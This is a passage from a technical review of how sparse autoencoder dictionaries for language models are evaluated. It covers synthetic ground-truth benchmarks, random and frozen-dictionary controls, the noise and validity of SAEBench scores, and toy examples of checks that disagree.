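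A third measure, uniqueness, is the number of different true features that are the best match for at least one learned feature, divided by the number of learned features. If 4,096 learned features have only 2,048 different best matches, uniqueness is 0.5. A low value would reveal that many learned features are near-copies of each other.

### Correlated and hierarchical features

Korznikov and colleagues' features fire independently, whereas real concepts often occur together or imply one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added both kinds of structure. Their standard data have 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. They arranged 10,880 of the true features in 128 trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire. For example, "lease" and "employment agreement" could each fire only when "contract" does,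 and never together. They also added weak random correlations between features. They recommend a dictionary of only 4,096 features, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer features than the model does.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with a GT-F1 of about 0.88, although they were poor at reconstruction. Logistic classifiers trained on the same activations with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed to tell when these features were present, and the SAEs lost some of it. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

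Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on these data and got a different ranking. With 20 active features, TopK's directions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true ones, compared with 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they found that Matryoshka did better than JumpReLU and BatchTopK. They had modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of dead features, and the two teams measured similarity differently. A low recovery figure may therefore reflect the particular way a design was trained more than the design itself.

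The two sets of artificial data also differ in how crowded their features are. In SynthSAEBench, a typical feature's nearest neighbour has a similarity of about 0.15, ignoring sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce similar crowding in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, that similarity is about 0.36, so interference is probably much worse than in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, but less crowding would make it easier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

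Artificial data are most useful for exposing faults. Every true feature in them is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail on a model that represents some concepts in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that several of the benchmark's results match earlier findings on language models, including the good features and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This makes the benchmark more credible, but they still recommend confirming any promising result on a real model.

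### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

The benchmark also showed that matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well for the wrong reason. These SAEs choose features one at a time. They activate the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtract that feature's contribution, and repeat on what is left.

The first worked example shows why this can help. Its dictionary had directions for contracts at (1, 0), French text at (−0.5, 0.866) and recipes at (−0.5, −0.866), and the encoder missed the contract in a French lease. Matching pursuit would activate the French feature first, with strength 1.5. Subtracting that feature's contribution from the lease leaves (0.75, 0.433), which is closest to the contract direction, so the contract feature would correctly activate next.

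Now suppose the text is a French poem. Its activation contains the French direction with strength 2 and a poetry direction, (0.8, 0.6), with strength 1, but the dictionary has no poetry feature. After matching pursuit activates the French feature, (0.86, 0.50) is left over. The contract feature fits this remainder best, and activating it lowers the squared error from 0.99 to 0.25, although the poem has nothing to do with contracts. The ordinary encoder leaves the contract feature at zero because the feature's total is −0.2.

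Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found large-scale evidence of this. They kept the number of true features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every SAE design except matching pursuit, for which it rose while GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. The matching pursuit SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error. On a language model, where researchers could have seen only the reconstruction, these SAEs would have appeared to improve.

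### Three partly random dictionaries

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They trained dictionaries in which some part was random and had to stay random, or nearly so:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values. Only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights keep their random starting values. The SAE can learn only the directions and the thresholds above which features fire.
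- In the softly frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. After every training step, the software pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

The third control came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. Training might therefore get most of its reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. The measurements of movement cover only the first 10% of training, though, so they don't show how far the directions eventually move.

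They trained the controls and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens and compared them on reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, for which they used RAVEL. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
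| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The softly frozen dictionary had an average interpretability detection score of 0.87 over 200 features, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. GPT-4o-mini was both labeller and judge.

### Do the controls match trained dictionaries?

According to the paper's abstract, the controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single control achieved all three scores. The interpretability and editing scores come from the softly frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 for probing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 for editing. Choosing the best control for each test makes the controls as a group look stronger than any one of them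 is.

An intervention that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the trained dictionary's score of 0.72 is a gain of about 0.22. The frozen decoder, whose directions are random, achieves only about a quarter of that gain. In probing, where guessing also scores 0.5, it achieves almost nine-tenths of the trained dictionary's gain. Random directions are therefore nearly as good as trained ones for probing, but much worse for editing.

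Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the gaps between trained dictionaries and controls were statistically significant. Their 30 comparisons covered two SAE designs, three layers (two in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B) and five versions of the controls, counting the two ways of drawing random starting values for the fully frozen ones. The trained dictionary was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

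Ten of the editing comparisons showed no significant gap. These include all six with the softly frozen decoder. The other four come from one design at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where even the trained dictionary scored only 0.51, which left almost no gain for freezing to reduce. In every other comparison, fully freezing the decoder or encoder made editing significantly worse.

These counts are rough. With only three training runs per dictionary, the tests could easily miss a real gap, so a non-significant result does not show that two dictionaries match. But at least one control failed to train. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 in probing, so the trained dictionary beat it easily. The interpretability comparison comes from a single run and has no significance test.

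"Match" is therefore too strong a word for the controls in general, though it is fair for the softly frozen decoder on causal editing and roughly fair for it on interpretability. Even so, with a gap of 0.03, an interpretability score can show little of what training has added. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs, and the results support that narrower conclusion.

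The interpretability result is also less surprising than it sounds because the test, like probing, uses only the activation values. These come from the encoder, which is still trained freely when the decoder is softly frozen. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Some of those were still clearly interpretable, so an impressive example from a dictionary is weak evidence of how much the dictionary has learned.

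### How random is a softly frozen direction?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 with a random start sounds restrictive, but it lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. Suppose a feature starts at r and the best direction for it would be t. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two arbitrary directions are nearly perpendicular, so take r · t = 0. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Its similarity to the start is 0.8, so the rule allows it, and its similarity to the target is 0.6. The best-placed of 73,728 random directions would start with a similarity of about 0.09 to any one target, and could then reach 0.67.

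Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct for an exact match but does not rule out the partial alignment in the formula. A direction with a similarity of 0.6 would fail the 0.8 rule used on the artificial data but can still carry a good deal of information about its target. A softly frozen dictionary is better described as partly trained than as random.

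They also tightened the limit to 0.90 and 0.95, at which a direction can reach a perpendicular target with a similarity of only √(1 − 0.90²) = 0.44 and √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31. The last row of this table is the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, which is why its scores differ slightly from those above:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to the target | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
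|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The stricter runs partly answer the objection. At 0.95, each direction can turn at most 18 degrees from its random start, too little to come close to an arbitrary target, but the dictionary keeps about four-fifths of the gain in editing. A good RAVEL score therefore doesn't require directions that are individually right. Random directions alone are not enough for editing, though, because most of the gain disappears when the directions can't move at all.

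Small turns may have such large effects because RAVEL transfers a whole group of features at once. Suppose ten features each have a similarity of 0.31 to the same target and are otherwise random. Their sum, at equal strengths, has a component of 3.1 along the target and about 3.0 in other directions, so its similarity to the target is about 0.72. The group can therefore represent a concept that none of its members represents well. This would explain the editing scores even if the individual features are not trustworthy, but nobody has tested this directly.

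Probing scores hardly depend on the limit, and fall between 0.64 and 0.67 in all the restricted dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance. With five features instead of one, the gap between the trained dictionary and the softly frozen one widened, with the trained dictionary scoring 0.85 and the softly frozen one 0.72.

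### Tasks on which random dictionaries fall behind

Other tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues note that frozen random dictionaries do worse when a researcher tries to control the model's behaviour on a particular task by changing only a few features. Comparing dictionaries by ablating single features needs more care, because researchers usually measure a feature's effect at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token depends on the dictionary. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same random start, two of them softly frozen, and ablated the same features in each. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature fired most strongly at the same token in any two of these SAEs only about 14% of the time. Most of the apparent disagreement about a feature's effect disappeared when Noël measured all six at the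 same tokens, so comparisons between trained and frozen dictionaries should also use the same tokens.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tests features on a practical task, finding corresponding entries in different collections, such as biomedical vocabularies. Its method compares entries by the features they share and gives more weight to rare features. As a control, it replaces the SAE's encoder with a random one that has the same number of features (131,072) and nearly the same average number of active features. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so ranking it second instead of first halves the credit. On the biomedical tasks, the trained encoder scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random one. The random encoder also did worse than comparing the original activations directly.

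Before running the control, the study set how many of its 16 main comparisons the trained encoder had to win for its claim to stand. This is a good safeguard against reinterpreting a disappointing result. The control was somewhat weakened, though, because 11% of the random features never fired in the calibration sample and a typical input activated only 50 random features, well below the average of about 123. Matching the average L0 does not guarantee that two dictionaries are equally sparse on each input.

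For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls on the same data, running every test on them, and reporting the gap for each test separately, with several training runs if possible. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training the controls is practical for a model of this size. The same comparison works for a single feature. If the contract feature has an F1 of 76% and the best of 73,728 features in a frozen dictionary reaches 70%, the 76% is much less impressive.

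### SAEs trained on random language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model and train the SAE as usual. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, even a repeated one.

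Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the team used fuzzing to score the labels. For the largest model, the scores from trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

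A random model can get a good score because it still treats the same token in a consistent way. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z contains mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same. The output is therefore still a sparse sum, and an SAE can find features in it that the layer never learned. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, but in small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network preserved this kind of structure and could make its input look sparser. They did not determine which of these effects explains the results for language models.

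The team found that features in the trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract concepts. In the random models, the spread was generally lower and did not increase in the same way, so many features fired on only one or a few tokens. A feature that fires only on the word "tenant" is easy to label and predict, whether or not the model has learned anything about tenants.

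Such a feature may be monosemantic and correctly labeled, so its high score can be accurate. The control shows only that a good average interpretability score does not establish that the model learned the features through training. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that features from trained models are meaningless. Other tests, including most of those in SAEBench, are better at distinguishing trained models from random ones, and earlier work on chess found far more meaningful structure in trained models.

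Comparing an SAE with a frozen dictionary shows how much of its score depends on what the SAE learned, while comparing it with an SAE trained on a random language model shows how much depends on what the language model learned. For the contract feature, a useful comparison would be the best contract feature from an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model. That feature might fire reliably on the words "contract" and "tenant", but it would probably do much worse at recognising a clause about roof repairs that contains neither word, or at ignoring a sentence about children who contract a disease.

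## How reliable the scores are

To interpret a gap of 0.03 between the scores of a trained dictionary and a partly random one, we need to know how much the scores would change if the same evaluation were run again. In May 2026, Chanin measured this for SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE evaluations, which he had helped build. He found that several of its scores were too noisy, or too loosely related to quality, to support the comparisons researchers make with them.

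### What SAEBench covers

Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench in 2025 together with more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. It has eight evaluations, which cover the five questions unevenly:

| Question | Evaluations in SAEBench | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dictionary preserve the activity? | Loss recovered | |
| Does a feature respond to one concept? | Sparse probing, absorption | Concepts without labelled data |
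| Can people recognise the concept? | Automated interpretability | Judgements by people |
| Does the output depend on the feature? | RAVEL, unlearning; SCR and TPP for classifiers only | Effects of single features |
| Does it survive rewording, new data and retraining? | None | All three |

To measure unlearning, the researcher picks features that fire on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how many questions about dangerous biology the model then gets wrong while still answering at least 99% of unrelated questions correctly.

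Each of the eight evaluations produces one number for a whole dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining these numbers into an overall score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

The main finding was that Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, but did best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Choosing a design by reconstruction alone would therefore have ruled out the one that separated concepts best. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs at separating concepts grew with dictionary size. But their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly.

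### Five properties of a good score

Chanin audited RAVEL, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. He argues that a good score should have five properties:

1. It rises with the dictionary's true quality, where that is known.
2. It rises as training proceeds.
3. It hardly changes when the same dictionary is evaluated again with another random seed.
4. It differs between dictionaries by much more than it fluctuates from one checkpoint of a training run to the next.
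5. It ranks dictionaries the same way when the researcher changes a setting that shouldn't matter.

The second property is debatable. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and sparsity encourages absorption, so a dictionary could get worse at separating concepts while its training loss improves. A score that falls during training may therefore be faulty, but the fall alone doesn't prove it.

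No single set of SAEs can test all five properties, so Chanin ran three tests. He tested the first property by comparing scores with true quality for 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. He tested the third by evaluating one published SAE five times with different seeds. He tested the other three by tracking the scores of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B through training.

### Reseed noise and the smallest reliable difference

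Reseed noise comes from random choices in the evaluation, such as which features the judge sees. SAEBench requires its evaluations to be deterministic, which a fixed seed achieves. But fixing the seed only hides the noise, because a different seed would have produced a different score.

Suppose a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ only 5% of the time. But Chanin had to estimate it from five runs, and such an estimate, s, is itself uncertain. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

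smallest reliable difference = t × s × √2 = 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93s

For automated interpretability, s = 0.004, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016. For RAVEL's cause score, s = 0.019, and the smallest reliable difference is 0.075. These are some of the results for an SAE with about 65,000 features:

| Score | Mean | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
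| Sparse probing, standard, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, mean of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features ablated | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 features ablated | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With ten features ablated, the smallest reliable difference for TPP is larger than the score itself.

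RAVEL's mean score varies much less between runs than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Those scores each have a standard deviation of 0.018, so if their errors were independent, the mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. It is actually 0.001, so the errors must mostly cancel, probably because a run that happens to transfer more features changes more of the target answers and also more of the others. One run is enough to compare two SAEs by the mean, but not to tell whether the better one gained on cause or on isolation.

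The noise also depends on the number of features sampled. When the automated interpretability test used 200 features instead of 1,000, s was about 0.010. Korznikov and colleagues' single run also used 200 features. If its noise was similar, the 0.03 gap between their trained and softly frozen dictionaries could easily be due to chance.

Repeating the evaluation helps. With five runs for each SAE, the formula becomes t × s × √(2/5). Here t is 2.306, so the result is about 1.46s, or 0.028 for RAVEL's cause score. The paper gives a multiplier of about 1.0, which is lower than its own formula produces. The noise also varied by a factor of up to two among the four published SAEs that Chanin tested, so a close comparison needs its own estimate of s.

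### Why SCR and TPP fail

SCR and TPP ablate the N features most relevant to a concept and measure how classifiers' accuracy changes. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Both scores fell in all four SAEs as training went on when 50 or more features were ablated. The probing scores, the automated interpretability score and RAVEL's mean all rose.

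Karvonen and colleagues already considered 500 features too many to be useful. Results for small N are more mixed. TPP rose in all four SAEs at N = 10 and in three of them at N = 20, so Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training is true only for large N. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at N = 10. In one of them it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens. The total drop over the period measured was about 0.09, three times the smallest reliable difference.

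The artificial data provide stronger evidence because the true features are known. At N = 10, SCR had a respectable rank correlation of 0.65 with GT-MCC, which measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. The correlation fell to −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500, meaning that better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even at N = 10, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

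One possible reason is that SCR always ablates the same number of features. Suppose it ablates ten. If a perfect dictionary has a single feature for gender, the other nine may carry information about professions that the classifier needs. A worse dictionary might spread gender over all ten, so ablating them would remove less of that information. Chanin did not test this explanation.

TPP is unreliable in a different way. At N = 10, its correlation was −0.03 with GT-MCC and −0.69 with GT-F1, which measures whether features fire at the right times. At N = 500, its correlation with GT-MCC was 0.60, but TPP falls during training at that setting.

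Chanin recommends against using either score. The remaining evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. The absorption result is probably reliable because the differences between designs were large, although Chanin didn't audit that evaluation.

### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Most papers on SAE design compare dictionaries that differ in one detail. To test whether the scores can detect such differences, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested portions each training step used. He trained each variant from three random seeds and scored it at nine points after a warm-up. He then divided the variance of each score into three parts:

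variant share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

V_variant is the variance between the variants' averages, V_seed is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and V_checkpoint is the variance within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20: three measures of reconstruction, the share of live features, the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one and with five features, and RAVEL's mean. RAVEL's mean is the least convincing of the seven, because the training seed accounted for 26% of its variance and the variant for 25%. Its rankings from different training seeds had an average correlation of only 0.20. The simulations treated all measurements as independent, so they understate how often differences between training runs alone could push a score past 0.20.

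For standard sparse probing with one feature, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in scores and the SAE variant for 5%. Because the noise comes from training, a researcher would have to train each variant several times rather than evaluate the same SAE repeatedly.

Chanin also compared how different scores ranked the same SAEs, leaving out scores that varied less between SAEs than between checkpoints. The average rank correlation between two scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Two rankings of four SAEs that differ only by a swap of neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, so 0.44 is loose agreement and 0.08 is almost none.

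Some disagreement between the scores is legitimate, since Karvonen and colleagues chose the evaluations to measure different things. But the one-feature and ten-feature versions of standard sparse probing are both supposed to measure how well a few features capture a concept, and their scores had a correlation of −0.4 on the similar SAEs. Any single correlation is very uncertain with only four SAEs, but the low average correlation and the small variant shares together suggest that most of the disagreement on similar SAEs is noise. Researchers who test a small design change on the whole suite will probably find some score that appears to improve.

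### Why more datasets help

Standard sparse probing in SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The steadier version, sae-probes, comes from work by Kantamneni and colleagues and uses 113 datasets with one task each. It also sets the strength of the classifier's regularisation by cross-validation, so the result depends less on how the researcher set up the classifier.

If the errors on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of their average is proportional to 1/√n, so going from 35 tasks to 113 should reduce it by a factor of √(113/35) ≈ 1.8. If tasks from one dataset share the same errors, the relevant change is from five datasets to 113, and the factor could be as high as 4.8. With one feature, the measured noise fell from 0.009 to 0.001, so the number of tasks probably doesn't explain all the improvement. Chanin didn't test the two changes separately. On an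 SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the noise was 0.003 with either version.

Sae-probes also separated the four very different SAEs more clearly than the standard version did. Its differences between the SAEs were five to seven times as large as the fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was three to four for the standard version, 1.8 for automated interpretability, and 14 for squared reconstruction error.

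### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if that result is right. A count of the features in a dictionary would be perfectly reliable, but it would not measure quality. An unreliable score can't be valid for a single comparison, because much of the result is due to chance.

Chanin demonstrated the difference by shuffling the decoder of a published SAE, so that each feature kept its firing pattern but received another feature's direction. The contract feature would still fire on leases but might add the direction for recipes to the reconstruction. He also replaced the encoder with a random one that had almost the same L0:

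| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, standard, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, mean | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Three of the steadiest scores did not change at all when the directions were wrong, because they use only the encoder. All three fell when the encoder was random, so they are still valid measures of when features fire. But they provide no evidence that steering with a feature's direction will have the effect its label suggests.

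On the artificial data, sparse probing scores correlated with GT-MCC at 0.48 to 0.87 for the concepts that the SAEs could be expected to learn. This is surprising, because GT-MCC depends only on the decoder. The correlation probably arises because a normally trained SAE with a good encoder also has a good decoder. Sparse probing also stopped distinguishing between good dictionaries. With 16 features, nearly all the trained SAEs were more than 99% accurate on single true features, although their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

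Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way because both need real text and a real language model. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give a reason for caution about RAVEL. They compared the scores of 246 SAEBench dictionaries, though only those for Gemma-2-2B had RAVEL scores. The rank correlation with loss recovered was 0.97 for RAVEL's mean score and 0.77 for TPP. They argue that both scores mostly reflect reconstruction, because a dictionary has to capture an attribute before anyone can transfer it.

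SAEBench's version of RAVEL makes this more likely because it runs the model on the edited reconstruction without adding the reconstruction error back. This is probably also why the shuffled SAE scored 0.29, well below the roughly 0.5 that an intervention scores when it changes nothing. The dictionaries also ranged widely in L0, and a higher L0 improves both RAVEL and loss recovered. At the same L0, Matryoshka SAEs did better on RAVEL despite reconstructing slightly worse, so the score must also partly reflect separation.

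### From a dictionary's average to one feature

Automated interpretability can rank very different dictionaries because it averages over many features. In SAEBench, the judge sees only 14 passages for each feature: ten random ones, and four that activate it. Suppose the judge is right about 84% of passages for the contract feature in the long run. Its score on 14 passages then has a standard error of

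√(0.84 × 0.16 / 14) = 0.098

so one test could easily produce anything from 0.65 to 1. Averaged over 1,000 such features, the standard error is 0.098 / √1,000 = 0.003, close to the 0.004 that Chanin measured. Estimating the contract feature's own accuracy to within 0.05 would take about 200 passages.

The mix of passages makes a single score even harder to interpret. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so if none of those ten activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10 / 14 = 0.71. The contract feature could therefore score 0.71 even if its label never helped the judge find a contract.

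An average can also hide differences between kinds of feature. Zhang and Wang divided the features in each dictionary by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation. A language model then read a feature's label and ranked three passages by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would produce the correct order one time in six. The model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small, but in BatchTopK SAEs it was 5.9 points. Dominant features supply most of what a reader sees when inspecting a passage, but an ordinary average gives them no extra weight.

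Van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of single features' scores directly. They scored about 250 features each from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then repeated the test with newly drawn example passages. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

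For detection, the ICC was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, where 1 would mean that every feature kept its score. The dictionary's average didn't show this, because the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 even across four collections of text. A low ICC can also arise when the features are all about equally interpretable, but then ranking them makes little sense.

The ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw were about as likely to be in the next draw's top ten as features picked at random. Two random sets of ten from the 250 features share 0.4 features on average. Someone who used these scores to choose the ten "most interpretable" features for a monitoring tool would be choosing largely by luck.

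Rewording the labels mattered much less, with an ICC of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. The labels stayed similar in meaning when the scores changed, so comparing labels would not have revealed the problem. Fuzzing scores, however, were unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws before interpreting any scores, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Averaging over draws also makes each feature's score more reliable. If a single draw has an ICC of r, the average of n draws has an ICC of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, would take 14 draws with the Pythia ICC and 40 with the Apertus ICC.

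## Why passing one check does not imply passing another

A dictionary can score well on one check and poorly on another because the scores are noisy. But the checks also measure different properties, so this could happen even if every score were perfectly reliable. A model with only two concepts is enough to show this.

### Two concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activation vector has two entries, and exactly one of two concepts is present at a time. The first concept produces the vector (1, 0), and the second produces (0, 1). The model's output is the second entry, so it is 0 for the first concept and 1 for the second.

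Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Its encoder works as in the first worked example, with ReLU and the same three directions. For the first concept, the first two features fire with strength 1/√2, and the decoder returns

(0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1, 0)

For the second concept, the first and third features fire, and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1). The dictionary reconstructs both inputs exactly, even though its first feature fires equally on both concepts. Ablating that feature removes (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the output by 0.5 no matter which concept is present.

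An unrotated dictionary, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reconstructs both inputs exactly. Its first feature fires only on the first concept, but ablating it doesn't affect the output, which doesn't depend on the first entry.

| | Rotated dictionary | Unrotated dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Concepts that activate the first feature | Both | First only |
| Effect on the output of ablating it | −0.5 | 0 |

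The first feature of one dictionary is therefore causal but not monosemantic, while the first feature of the other is monosemantic but not causal, and both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error. Sparsity favours the unrotated dictionary, which needs one active feature per input instead of two and has an L1 penalty of 1 instead of 1.41. But the training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 would not favour it, since both dictionaries reach zero error with at most two active features.

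The rotated dictionary's second feature is more misleading. It fires only on the first concept, and ablating it raises the output from 0 to 0.5. A researcher would falsely conclude that the model uses the first concept to lower the output. The output rises because the second entries of the two active features, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel in the intact reconstruction, and the ablation removes one of them.

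### A fragile feature and a stable one

A feature can be clear to people but stop firing when a passage is reworded. Suppose we change the unrotated dictionary so that its (0, 1) feature fires only above a threshold of 0.9, and a paraphrase changes the activation from (0, 1) to (0, 0.8). The feature stops firing, although the model's output falls only to 0.8. Someone who reads only the passages on which the feature fires would miss this failure and still find the feature perfectly clear.

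In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a real Gemma-2-9B feature that detects mentions of living rooms. Its AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, or 0.5 for guessing) was 0.99 in English and 0.64 on French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. The problem is partly the label, since "living room in English" would be accurate.

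A feature can be stable but meaningless. Suppose the activation vector has a third entry that varies evenly between 0 and 100, independently of both concepts. If each concept is present half the time, this entry accounts for 99.94% of the variance. Every training run would learn a feature for (0, 0, 1), and a dictionary with only that feature would explain the same share of the variance. But the feature would carry no information about which concept is present, and the output would not depend on it.

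Language models have something like this third entry. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few unusually large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. In five of the ten, the dictionary had one or two features closely aligned with that direction, and these recurred in every training run. Earlier work found that such values can be mostly independent of the input. They may still have a function in the model, since they affect where its attention heads attend, so they are "meaningless" only as information about the text.

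The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. If it accounts for a share w of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the fraction of variance left unexplained in the other directions is about 1 / (1 − w) times the overall unexplained fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this factor was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

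### Ten pairs of checks

Five checks make ten pairs, and earlier results include a case for each:

| Passes | Fails | What separates them | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Monosemanticity | Accidental overlaps between directions can lower the error | As overlap grew, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but matched the true features less well |
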